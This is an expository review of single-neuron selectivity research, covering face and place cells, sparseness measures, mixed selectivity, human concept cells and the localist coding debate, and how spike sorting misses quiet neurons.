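The evidence for face cells is stronger than the evidence for the hand cell because researchers have found many more of them. Perrett, Rolls and Caan (1982) recorded 497 cells in a groove of the temporal lobe in three awake monkeys. At least 48 of them responded two to ten times as strongly to faces as to gratings, simple shapes or other objects. When the experimenters covered parts of the face, they found that different cells depended on different parts, such as the eyes or the hair. Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006) used brain imaging to locate a patch of cortex that was more active for faces, then recorded there. About 97% of the visually responsive cells in the patch were selective for faces, which is close to what Konorski meant by a gnostic field.

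Even so, "face" may not be the best description of what these cells respond to. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, found that a cell's responses to objects other than faces predicted how much more strongly it responded to faces. This suggests that the cells respond to visual properties that faces have in abundance and other objects have to some degree, rather than to faces alone.

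Some cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, are labeled very differently, by the animal's location. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) recorded 76 hippocampal cells in rats that were free to move. Eight fired only or mostly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing a particular direction. On this rather thin evidence, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky called the hippocampus a spatial map. Many laboratories have since confirmed that "place cells" exist.

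Place cells are easier to test thoroughly than cells that respond to pictures, because a rat can visit every part of a small box in one session, but a monkey can't look at every possible picture. However, the resulting label applies only to that box. Muller and Kubie (1987) found that when they moved rats to an enclosure of a different shape, many cells fired in an unrelated place or stopped firing. Eliav and colleagues (2021) recorded from bats flying through a 200-meter tunnel and found that many cells had several preferred places, ranging from less than a meter long to more than 30 meters. In an ordinary laboratory box, the same cell could easily appear to have just one.

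### Putting a number on selectivity

Labels don't say how selective a cell is, so researchers also compute a lifetime sparseness index from its responses to a fixed set of stimuli. If the cell fires at rates r₁ to rₙ for n stimuli, the usual calculation is

a = (Σ rᵢ / n)² / (Σ rᵢ² / n)

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

The quantity a is the square of the average rate divided by the average of the squared rates. It equals 1 if the cell responds equally to everything and 1/n if it responds to a single stimulus. S reverses and rescales this, so that 0 means no selectivity and 1 means a response to one stimulus only. Here are three imaginary cells, each tested with five pictures:

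| Cell | Spikes per second | a | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favorite | 20, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Same preferences, with 10 added to every rate | 30, 15, 10, 10, 10 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Weak preferences | 12, 10, 9, 8, 11 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The top two cells differ only in their baseline firing, but the index falls from 0.88 to 0.26. Baseline firing also had a large effect in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, where Rolls and Tovee (1995) tested 14 face-selective cells with 23 faces and 45 other images. The average a was 0.65, which suggests rather broad responses, but it dropped to 0.33 when they subtracted each cell's spontaneous firing. For the faces alone it was 0.60 after the same subtraction, so the cells separated faces from other things much better than one face from another. Rolls and Tovee concluded that information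 about a face's identity is spread over many cells.

The index also depends on how the experimenter presents the stimuli. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded 61 cells in two awake monkeys while showing movies that imitated what the eye receives when a monkey looks around a natural scene. S averaged 0.41 when the movie covered only the cell's receptive field and 0.62 when it was four times as wide. Images outside the receptive field do not drive the cell by themselves, but they made its responses sparser. Competition between cells, as in the sparse coding model, predicts an effect like this, but other kinds of suppression could also produce it. Whatever the cause, small isolated stimuli make these cells look less selective than they are in natural conditions.

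### Position along an axis

A cell can be selective without preferring any particular thing. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, recorded 205 cells in the face patches of two monkeys. They showed 2,000 computer-generated faces, each described by 50 numbers. Half of the numbers gave the shape of the face, such as the positions of its features, and half gave its appearance, such as the tone of its skin. A cell's firing rate was approximately

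r = w·f + b

where f is the list of 50 numbers, w is a list of weights specific to the cell, and b is a constant. The weights define an axis in the space of faces, and the cell's firing rises steadily along it. Moving at right angles to the axis changes the face but not the firing.

If each face is described by only two numbers, a cell might weight them by 0.8 and 0.6. Faces at (5, 0) and (2, 4) both give a weighted sum of 4, so the cell responds equally to them, although they may look very different. Chang and Tsao tested this prediction by generating faces that differed a lot but had the same position on a cell's axis, and the responses were nearly the same. They also reconstructed the faces the monkeys saw quite accurately from the firing of about 200 cells.

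If an experimenter showed a cell photographs of 50 people, it might respond strongly only to the two who lay furthest along its axis, and the experimenter might name the cell after them. But the cell doesn't stand for a particular person. It is still interpretable, because a short formula predicts its response across the whole range of faces, though its axis may combine jaw width with eyebrow darkness in a way that no ordinary word describes.

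### Why mixed cells can be useful

The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and following rules, has even fewer cells with simple labels. In *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analyzed 237 prefrontal cells in monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two objects and then either recognize or reproduce it, depending on the task. Many cells responded to combinations of the task, the objects and their order, and a cell's response to one of these often depended on the others.

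The theoretical case for such cells comes from what a later cell can do with their output. Suppose a later cell should fire when exactly one of two lights, A and B, is on, a rule known as exclusive or. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. If one input cell signals A and another signals B, with weights w₁ and w₂, there are four requirements:

- With neither light on, the sum is 0, so θ must be at least 0.
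- With only A on, w₁ must exceed θ.
- With only B on, w₂ must exceed θ.
- With both on, w₁ + w₂ must not exceed θ.

No weights satisfy all four. If w₁ and w₂ each exceed θ, their sum exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ because θ isn't negative.

Adding an input cell that fires only when both lights are on solves the problem. If the original two inputs have weights of 1 and the new one has a weight of −2, the sum is 1 for either light alone and 0 for neither or both, so a threshold of 0.5 works. The new cell must mix the two signals nonlinearly, meaning that the effect of one light on its firing depends on the other. A cell that fires in proportion to A + B responds to each light, but it adds nothing that the later cell couldn't already compute.

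There are 16 ways to divide the four situations into "fire" and "don't fire". A threshold on the two unmixed cells can produce 14 of them, and adding the mixed cell makes all 16 possible. The two unmixed cells place the four situations at the corners of a square, and the mixed cell lifts one corner out of the plane. In larger tasks, the number of dimensions that the responses span measures the same kind of flexibility. Rigotti and colleagues found that this number was close to the maximum when the monkeys answered correctly and lower when they made errors. This correlation supports the theory, but a lapse of attention could both reduce the number of dimensions and cause the errors.

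By this argument, a population needs nonlinear mixtures, but its cells need not be hard to interpret. The extra cell in the example has a clear label, "both lights on". Whether real cells fall into distinct categories seems to vary by brain region. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) found no distinct categories of cell in the parietal cortex of rats making decisions, whereas Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) found that cells in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex fell into clusters, some of which tracked a single decision variable.

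When cells mix properties, a combination of cells may be easier to interpret than any one of them alone. Klindt and colleagues looked for such combinations by grouping similar patterns of activity. They then used an automatic measure of image similarity to check whether the pictures that most strongly activated each combination looked alike. In an image-recognition network, the pictures were more alike for combinations than for single units. The same was largely true in three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain. The measure is a substitute for human judgment, which it matched well for the network's early layers but not for its later ones.

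### Cells with two preferences

Nearly all of these experiments looked for what makes a cell fire more. Two studies from 2026 also looked for what makes it fire less, in V4, an intermediate visual area whose cells respond to features such as texture, color and curves. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) recorded V4 cells in macaques and trained a neural network to predict each cell's responses to photographs. They searched 500,000 photographs for the ten with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest, and showed these to the monkeys in a later session.

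The predictions held up. The typical preferred image drew a stronger response from a cell than 98.5% of randomly chosen photographs, and the typical "anti-preferred" image drew a stronger response than only 5.5% of them. The anti-preferred images suppressed the cells, pushing their firing below its level during a blank gray screen. Many of them contained features just as vivid as those in the preferred images. The two kinds of image were not obvious opposites, and across 219 modeled cells, knowing what a cell preferred gave little information about what suppressed it.

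Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found the same pattern in the primary visual cortex and V4 of macaques and in three visual areas of mice. They trained networks to imitate the cells and ran 1.2 million images through the models of the macaque cells. They identified sparse cells by skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution of a cell's responses is. By their cutoff, which they say is a matter of convenience, 71% of the modeled cells in the macaques' primary visual cortex and 82% of those in V4 were not sparse. These cells fired at a noticeable rate even without a stimulus, and some images raised that rate while others lowered it. The V4 figure covers only the 52% of recorded cells that the models predicted well enough to include.

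Cells that rarely fire at rest may receive just as much selective inhibition as non-sparse cells, but their firing rate can barely drop, so an electrode that records only spikes can't detect the inhibition. The two ends of a non-sparse cell's firing range are the closest biological counterpart to the two poles of an MLP neuron, although the cell signals one end by firing less.

For these cells, Karantzas and colleagues describe an axis that runs from the images that excite a cell least to those that excite it most. They compare it to the axes of Chang and Tsao's face cells, but the fit is much looser. In V4, an image's similarity to the two extremes explained on average 23% of the variation in the non-sparse cells' predicted responses, compared with 4% when randomly chosen images replaced the extremes.

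Gondur and colleagues also asked people to use such descriptions to guess which of two photographs would excite a modeled V4 cell more. Participants who had first seen both preferred and anti-preferred images did best. Seeing only the preferred images, the usual way to show what a cell responds to, helped no more than seeing none. But for units in an image-recognition network, the preferred images alone worked about as well as both sets.

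## Recordings from single neurons in people

Most of the cells in the animal experiments responded to how things look. People are better subjects for testing whether a cell can respond to what a thing *is*, because they can read its name and tell the experimenter whether they recognize it. But researchers can record single cells in people only when surgeons have a medical reason to put electrodes in the brain, usually epilepsy.

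### Electrodes placed for medical reasons

When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures, surgeons may be able to remove the tissue where the seizures start. If other tests can't locate that tissue, the surgeons implant thin depth electrodes and wait for seizures, typically for a week or more. Researchers can record single cells by passing a bundle of much finer wires through each electrode's hollow shaft. In *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie*, Darcher, Gerken and colleagues (2026) describe bundles of eight recording wires and a reference wire, each 40 micrometers thick.

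The doctors decide where the electrodes go, and they often choose the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala and the neighboring entorhinal and parahippocampal cortex. Most of what researchers know about single cells in people therefore comes from this region in patients with epilepsy.

Most cells in the medial temporal lobe are nearly silent, and a session lasts only about half an hour, so experimenters begin with a screening session. They show the patient about 100 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient, and quickly work out which pictures excited at least one cell. Later, often on the same day, they show several different pictures of the people and things that excited a cell. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes screening as crucial to the discovery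 of concept cells, which respond to different pictures of a person, place or object and also to its name.

The second session also makes the evidence stronger than it was for Gross's hand cell. A cell that responded to one photograph by chance, or because of something in the background, is unlikely to respond to several new photographs of the same person.

### Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues used this method with eight patients in 21 testing sessions. A typical session had 89 pictures, with three to eight views of each of about 14 people or things, plus single pictures of others. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The patients pressed a key to indicate whether each picture showed a human face, a task meant to keep their attention on the screen.

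The recordings contained 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were "multi-units", signals that probably combine spikes from several neighboring cells. A unit counted as responsive if a picture raised its firing more than five standard deviations above its baseline average, with at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared. By this strict standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and they responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average.

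To test for invariance, Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured how well a unit's spike counts separated the pictures of one person from all the others. Their score is the probability that a random picture of that person evokes more spikes than a random picture of anything else, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They also computed the score for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures, and a unit passed only if the real group scored higher than all of them. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, with a median score of 0.94. Of the units that passed, 38 responded to a person, six to a building, five to an animal and two to a food.

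The most famous neuron recorded this way was a cell in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, with an average of about five spikes, and was almost silent for nearly all the other pictures. It did not respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt, which is odd if the cell simply detects her face.

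A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. It also responded to the written words "Halle Berry". A multi-unit in the hippocampus responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The two buildings look rather alike, so these responses could have reflected the patient's belief or the buildings' similar shape. However, the multi-unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower".

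Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed written names in 18 of the sessions. Only eight units responded both to a person or thing and to its name, but to no other name. These were 6% of the responsive units and less than 1% of all the units they recorded.

Quian Quiroga and three colleagues added spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes two of their examples. One cell in the hippocampus responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another, in the entorhinal cortex, responded to Saddam Hussein in all three forms and to nothing else they tested. Invariance across pictures, text and sound increased along the processing stages within the medial temporal lobe. The responses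 could form within a day or two.

### One response in a hundred

According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. This shouldn't be surprising, because a test with about 100 pictures covers only a small fraction of the thousands of things a patient knows.

Suppose a patient knows 20,000 people and things, and a cell responds to 100 of them, or 0.5%. If the experimenter shows pictures of 100 randomly chosen things, the possible results are:

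| Responses among 100 pictures | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.995^100 = 61% |
| Exactly one | 100 × 0.005 × 0.995^99 = 30% |
| Two or more | 9% |

If many cells are like this, 77% of those that respond to any of the pictures shown will respond to exactly one. Each of these cells will look like a cell for one person, although it also responds to 99 other things that the experimenter didn't show.

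A cell that responds to only one of the 20,000 things would be very hard to find, because the set would include the right picture in only one of 200 tests. Among 1,000 such cells, about five would respond, far fewer than Quian Quiroga and colleagues found. They made a similar argument, that finding a cell's preferred picture so quickly suggests the cell has other preferred pictures. The argument would be weaker if many more cells represent celebrities and relatives than obscure things, because the experimenters chose pictures that the patients were likely to know.

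Quian Quiroga and colleagues also pointed out that eight of their 51 invariant units responded to two people, or to a person and an object. This is weaker evidence than it seems that one cell can respond to two things, because six of the eight were multi-units, which could easily contain two cells with one preference each.

### How many cells, and how many things

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used this reasoning to estimate *a*, the fraction of things to which a cell responds, from 1,425 units in 34 sessions with 11 patients. For a cell that responds to one thing out of U, *a* is 1/U.

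The same number is also the average fraction of cells that respond to each thing. In a table with a row for each cell, a column for each thing, and a mark for every response, the average fraction of marked squares per row equals the average fraction per column.

The method assumes that each cell either responds or doesn't, that responses are independent, and that all cells share the same *a*. It works like this:

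1. If a session records N cells, the probability that a picture excites none of them is (1 − a)^N.
2. The probability that it excites at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − a)^N, and with S pictures the expected number that do so is S times this.
3. Before seeing the data, treat every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Then use Bayes' rule to give more weight to the values that better predict the number of effective pictures in the session.
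4. Average the resulting probability curves over all the sessions.

Counting the cells that never responded is essential. A cell that responded to none of 100 pictures could still have an *a* of around 1%, but dozens of such cells make that value much less likely.

The average estimate of *a* was 0.54% with the threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2% with a threshold of three, though more of the apparent responses at the looser threshold may have been noise. Waydo and colleagues concluded that *a* is most likely between 0.2% and 1%. If the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, 0.54% means that each thing activates roughly five million of them. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, each cell responds to about 50 to 150 of those kinds.

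The true *a* may be lower than these figures, because familiar pictures may evoke unusually many responses and electrodes tend to miss silent cells. It may be higher if some silent cells have nothing to do with representing objects and so should not count. Leaving out half of the unresponsive cells raises the estimate to 0.9%. Waydo and colleagues also considered whether the cells track things the patient has encountered recently. Each cell might then respond to only one or a few of perhaps hundreds of things in the current set, although each thing would still activate millions of cells.

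The assumption that all cells share the same *a* is the weakest part of the calculation. For a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures, an *a* of 0.54% predicts that 17.9 pictures will excite at least one unit and that 15.9 units will respond to at least one picture. The observed averages were 16.4 pictures and 7.9 units. The number of pictures is close to the prediction, but only half as many units responded as predicted, so those that did must have responded to more pictures each. The comparison is rough because sessions varied in size, but the twofold difference is still evidence against the assumption.

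*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) confirmed the problem in a later set of recordings. A model with a single *a* fit very badly. A model with two groups of cells fit well in the hippocampus, with 7% of the cells responding to 2.6% of the pictures and the other 93% responding to only about 0.1%. It fit less well in other areas, especially the parahippocampal cortex.

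By these figures, the smaller group produces two-thirds of all the responses, so the cells researchers notice are a poor guide to the typical cell. For someone who knows 20,000 things, a cell in the smaller group would respond to about 520 of them and a cell in the larger group to about 20, so even the nearly silent cells would not have just one preference each.

Waydo and colleagues also contrast their estimate with the figure of about 33% that Rolls and Tovee found in monkeys, but the two numbers measure different things. Rolls and Tovee's index reflects even small differences in firing rate, while Waydo's counts only responses above a high threshold. For example, a cell that fires ten spikes for one picture and one spike for each of 99 others scores 60% on the first measure and 1% on the second. Cells in the human medial temporal lobe may well be more selective than face cells in monkeys,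 but this comparison exaggerates the difference.

### The argument over localist coding

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers used single-cell recordings, including the human ones, to argue that the brain uses local, or "localist", codes for familiar words, faces and objects. He distinguished what a cell responds to from what it codes for. In one computer model of reading, the unit that codes for "blue" becomes partly active when the input is "blur", because the words share three letters, but it still codes for "blue". By the same logic, a cell that codes for Aniston could respond to Kudrow without coding for her.

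David Plaut and James McClelland disagreed with Bowers. McClelland had helped write the classic argument for distributed codes in 1986. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), they object that Bowers never defined "codes for" and suggest that he meant where the system stores its knowledge. Deleting the unit for "time" from the reading model stops the model from treating "time" as a word, so that unit does hold the knowledge. But recordings show only which cells become active, and several cells can be active for each thing under either kind of code.

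This is a good objection, but if recordings of activity can't establish that a code is localist, a cell's response to a second person can't establish that it isn't.

Plaut and McClelland also dispute Bowers's suggestion that the 50 to 150 things to which a cell responds, by Waydo's estimate, might all be the same person. They reply that the estimate concerns *distinct* things. A cell that responds to just one of them has an *a* of 1/U, so even the lowest value in Waydo's range, 0.2%, would mean that the patient knows only 500 things. The 0.1% that Magyar and Collins found for most hippocampal cells would raise this to 1,000, still far too few.

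Their deepest objection is that, for most objects, unlike grandmothers, it is hard to say what counts as one thing. Bowers presumably recognized his toast one morning although he had never seen that piece before. A cell for toast in general would ignore differences between kinds of toast that sometimes matter. If there is instead a cell for every piece he has ever eaten, recognizing a new piece depends on many of these cells together, so the code is no longer localist. This is a serious problem for a theory of all recognition, but less so for a theory of how we recognize particular people, who have clear identities.

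In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers replies to critics in general that the theory was only ever about familiar items. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale criticize experiments on the same grounds. This objection is weak against the human recordings, because many of the pictures showed celebrities, landmarks and members of the patient's family.

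Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman, who had both worked on the 2005 study, took a position between the two sides. In *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010), they favored measuring how sparse a code is over sorting codes into "localist" and "distributed", since real codes can fall anywhere in between. This fits the data better than either label. If each thing is represented by about five million cells, as estimated, then there isn't just one cell per person, but more than 99% of the cells still take no part in representing any given person.

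These cells are in the medial temporal lobe, which is another reason to doubt that they settle the dispute. Localist theories such as Bowers's are about how people recognize words, faces and objects, but people can still do this after losing much of this region. Surgeons removed a large part of it from both sides of a patient known as H.M.'s brain to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories of events, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, note that he performed about as well as other people on tests of perception.

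### Concepts, appearances and populations

The evidence for many apparent concept cells comes only from pictures, not names, and some of these cells may respond to a shared appearance. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, looked for cells of this kind using 500 photographs, ten from each of 50 categories.

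Cao and colleagues first mapped visual features using recordings from the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe. Larger electrodes there measured the combined activity of many cells in 14 patients. At many sites this activity rose steadily along an axis of visual features, much as the firing of Chang and Tsao's face cells did. Combining these axes gave a two-dimensional map on which similar pictures lie close together. One dimension runs from natural to artificial objects, and the other reflects whether the objects are animate.

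They then recorded 928 single neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of 20 patients and looked at where on the map each cell's spikes clustered. They compared this clustering with 1,000 random rearrangements of the cell's responses, and 106 cells, or 11%, were tuned to a particular region. These regions covered 10 to 15 categories on average, but only 20 to 30 pictures, so a cell often responded to some members of a category and not others. An experimenter who used only a few of the pictures could easily conclude that such a cell responded to a concept when it responded to a certain look.

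A second set of pictures, with 50 from each of ten categories, also produced region-tuned cells, which makes the result more convincing. But at the 5% chance level that Cao and colleagues use for their larger electrodes, about 46 of the 928 cells would seem region-tuned by chance, so the excess over chance may be closer to 60 cells than 106. The map also mixes appearance with meaning, because animals tend to look alike as well as belong to the same category. A region of visual features can't explain why a cell responds to both a photograph of Halle Berry and her written name.

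Arruda and Quian Quiroga make a similar objection to an earlier study of faces by Cao's group, arguing that relationships between the people shown could produce the same pattern as visual similarity. They also criticize that study for showing each picture only once and for setting the threshold for a response at just two standard deviations above baseline. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that cells in this region tend not to represent sensory features at all. That may not be true of every cell, since the region could contain both cells tuned to appearances and cells tuned to concepts. The clearest way to tell them apart is to test whether they respond to names.

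Neurons that seem unrelated when examined individually can still carry shared information as a group. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), Reber, Bausch and colleagues recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who saw ten pictures from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the population's responses to some of the pictures could identify the category of pictures it had not been trained on. The classifier would fail if every cell responded to one item and to nothing related to it, so the result is evidence against a strictly localist code for these pictures.

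Still pictures also differ from how we usually see people. Darcher and colleagues have published recordings of 2,286 neurons from 29 patients as they watched all of the film *500 Days of Summer*. The dataset has frame-by-frame labels for 53 features of the film, including the characters, locations and camera cuts. In an earlier analysis of these recordings, they found that individual neurons reliably marked boundaries between events, whereas information about the characters depended more on the activity of the population.

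The experiment was poorly suited to finding concept cells, so this result is only weak evidence against them. The researchers chose the film partly because German audiences mostly didn't know its cast, and they could not select characters to suit the cells they recorded. Still, the result suggests that a viewer's brain can follow a new character without many cells that respond clearly to that character alone.

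### What concept cells do in memory

Arruda and Quian Quiroga regard concept cells as building blocks of episodic memory, the memory of particular events. On their account, a group of these cells represents a person without perceptual detail and acts as a pointer to the cortex, where the details are stored. When someone meets a friend in a café, some of the cells for the friend start responding to the café as well. The resulting overlap between the two groups of cells links the friend and the café in memory.

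This would explain why many cells respond to related things that don't form a tidy category. The Aniston cell responded to Kudrow but not to the rest of the *Friends* cast. Another cell responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both fought Sylvester Stallone in the *Rocky* films, but not to Stallone. A third responded to airplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*.

These examples are only suggestive, because it is easy to find a connection between two celebrities after seeing that a cell responds to both. Experiments in which the researchers choose the connection are better evidence. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe one in which researchers paired an item that excited a cell with one that didn't, and cells began to respond to both. In about half of the cases, the new response came as quickly as the old one. This suggests that the cell itself had come to respond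 to the new item, since a response that depended on the patient first thinking of the original item should take longer.

In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) tracked cells overnight in 17 patients after each had learned a story. They built each story around up to 12 pictures that had excited cells in that patient. Of the 1,415 units they recorded, 339 responded to at least one picture in the evening or the next morning. They excluded 25 that responded to more than one, which left 314 "selective" units. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name of what their picture showed, and Niediek and colleagues call only these 86 "concept cells".

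The researchers removed units with several preferred pictures, so the fact that each of the remaining 314 has only one doesn't show how many other things might excite it. The response to the name is more informative, and it varied by brain area. In the amygdala, 43% of the selective units responded to the name, compared with 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex.

When the patients retold the story, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before the cell's preferred picture appeared than before other pictures. Nothing the patients could see at that point explained the increase, so recalling a thing seems to be enough to activate the cells that respond to it.

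The cells became active again during slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage. Cells for different parts of the story tended to fire close together in time, particularly during ripples, which are brief bursts of fast electrical waves in the hippocampus. The delays between the cells' firing were short enough to strengthen the connections between them, as Hebb's theory of cell assemblies requires. However, the cells did not fire in the order of the story.

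In rats, place cells can fire during sleep in the same order as the places the animal visited. Niediek and colleagues attribute the difference between these cells and the patients' concept cells to when the cells acquire their preferences. When a rat explores somewhere new, its place cells can acquire preferred places, and the order of those places may follow the order in which the cells already tended to fire. The patients' concept cells had their preferences before the story began, so there was no reason for their existing firing order to match the plot.

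## What electrodes miss

The cells described so far are those that electrodes happened to pick up while an animal or patient was seeing a fairly small set of stimuli. Most cells near an electrode never appear in its data. Studies of the recording method suggest that electrodes miss quiet cells most often, and a cell that responds to very few stimuli will usually be quiet. The highly selective cells that matter most to the dispute over interpretable units are therefore among the easiest to miss.

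### From a voltage to a cell

The tip of a recording electrode usually sits in the fluid between cells and measures a single voltage, to which many cells contribute. Spike sorting is the process of working out which spikes came from the same cell. Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga (2015), in *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, describe the usual steps:

1. Filter the voltage to keep only fast changes, roughly 300 to 3,000 cycles per second. This removes slow waves that come from about a millimeter of surrounding tissue.
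2. Set a threshold, and save two or three milliseconds of the trace around each point that crosses it.
3. Reduce each saved snippet to a few numbers that describe its shape.
4. Group similar snippets into clusters, and treat each cluster as one cell.

This can work because the shape of a spike at the electrode depends on the cell's branches, distance and orientation, so neighboring cells often look different. But each step can lose information or introduce errors. Some common filters make electrical interference look like a spike, or distort spikes enough to blur the difference between excitatory and inhibitory cells.

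The threshold for detecting spikes is typically three to five times σ, the standard deviation of the background noise. Computing σ from the whole trace overestimates it, because the trace also contains spikes. Suppose the noise has a σ of 10 microvolts and a busy cell's 100-microvolt spikes fill 2% of the trace. The standard deviation of the whole trace is then √(10² + 0.02 × 100²), or about 17 microvolts, and a threshold of four times that is 69 microvolts. A neighboring cell's 50-microvolt spikes would be missed because the first cell fires so much. Dividing the median absolute voltage by 0.6745 gives a better estimate of σ, because a few large spikes hardly change the median. In this example, it lowers the threshold to 41 microvolts, so the neighbor's spikes are detected.

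Clustering causes the most trouble. When a cell fires a rapid burst, its later spikes are often smaller, so the software may assign them to a second cell. When two cells fire almost together, their spikes add up to a new shape, which may form a cluster that corresponds to no cell. The electrode can also drift. Brain tissue settles slowly after an electrode goes in, so experimenters usually wait 30 to 60 minutes before recording. If the tissue keeps moving, a cell's spikes change shape, and its cluster may split or disappear. An experimenter could easily mistake this for a change in what the cell responds to.

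Mistaking two cells for one is the worst error for anyone trying to interpret them. Nearby cells in the human hippocampus respond to unrelated people and things, so a cluster that combines two looks like one cell with two unrelated preferences.

The standard check for merged cells relies on a cell being unable to fire again for about 2.5 milliseconds after a spike. Spikes closer together than that must come from different cells. If two independent cells each fire r times per second for T seconds, the expected number of such pairs is about 2 × 0.0025 × r² × T. In half an hour, two cells that each fire 10 times per second would produce about 900 of these pairs among 36,000 spikes, which is easy to notice. Two cells that each fire once every two seconds would produce about two among 1,800 spikes, so the check is weakest for quiet cells, including most of those in the human medial temporal lobe.

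Researchers rarely know which cell produced each spike, so they test spike sorting on simulated recordings. For *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues (2012) simulated up to 20 cells around one electrode. Three experts sorted the recordings without knowing the answers. They did almost perfectly with up to four cells, but the number they identified correctly never rose above about 8 to 10. In the crowded simulations, they were twice as likely to miss cells with low firing rates as cells with high ones.

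### A hundred cells nearby, fewer than ten in the data

Recordings made inside and outside the same cells in the rat hippocampus show that an electrode can pick out a cell's spikes from up to about 50 micrometers away. According to Rey and colleagues, about 100 neurons should lie within that distance, but researchers usually report fewer than ten from a single electrode. The figure of 100 is rough, since the density that Rey and colleagues give for a simulation of brain tissue, 300,000 neurons per cubic millimeter, would make it nearly 160. *Local Circuit Analysis with Integrated LargeScale Recording of Neuronal Activity and Optogenetics* (Buzsáki, 2014) estimates that about 1,000 neurons in rat cortex lie within 140 micrometers of an electrode, close enough for it to detect their spikes but mostly not close enough to tell them apart. Actual yields can be far lower, as in *Reconstructing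 the engram* (1997), where experiments in rats recorded up to 100 neurons at once from 48 wires, or about two per wire.

Several explanations are possible, and more than one may apply. Pushing an electrode into the brain damages cells, and the body of a probe can block signals from cells behind it. The software can't separate everything the electrode picks up. Some cells may not fire during the experiment.

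In 2006, Shoham and colleagues compared cells that rarely fire to dark matter, which astronomers can't observe directly. In *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, Levenstein and Okun (2022) credit them with suggesting that over 90% of cortical neurons are silent. Saak Ovsepian has gone further, arguing that most neurons in the intact brain are permanently silent. The science columnist Neuroskeptic was unconvinced by this claim in *Silent Neurons*.

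The number of cells missing from a recording doesn't by itself show how many are silent. If the software can separate only about ten cells, it will find about ten whether the electrode is next to 20 active cells or 100. Estimating how many cells are silent requires a method that finds cells whether or not they fire.

Electrodes can miss less in the retina. Segev, Goodhouse and colleagues (2004), in *Recording spikes from a large fraction of the ganglion cells*, used a dense array of electrodes on a patch of retina to record all or nearly all of its ganglion cells, whose fibers form the optic nerve. But ganglion cells lie in a thin layer that experimenters can place flat against an array, which isn't possible with a block of cortex.

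### Finding cells by touch

In cell-attached recording, the experimenter finds a cell by touching it with the tip of a fine glass pipette, so the cell doesn't need to fire to be detected. The method still favors cells that are easy to attach to, but there is no obvious reason why those cells should fire more often than others.

Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded 145 cells this way in awake rats while playing tones, and tested smaller groups of cells with sweeps, noise bursts and natural sounds. They did not tailor the sounds to each cell, because they wanted to know how the whole population responds to a given sound. In any 50-millisecond window, fewer than 5% of the cells raised their firing by more than 20 spikes per second, equivalent to one extra spike per window. Half of the cells they tested did not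 respond detectably to any of the sounds. Even without a sound, 16% of the cells produced half of all the spikes.

These results support a sparse code, but they don't show that each cell is selective for something we can name. As Hromádka and colleagues point out, a cell that barely responded might fire rapidly to a sound they didn't play.

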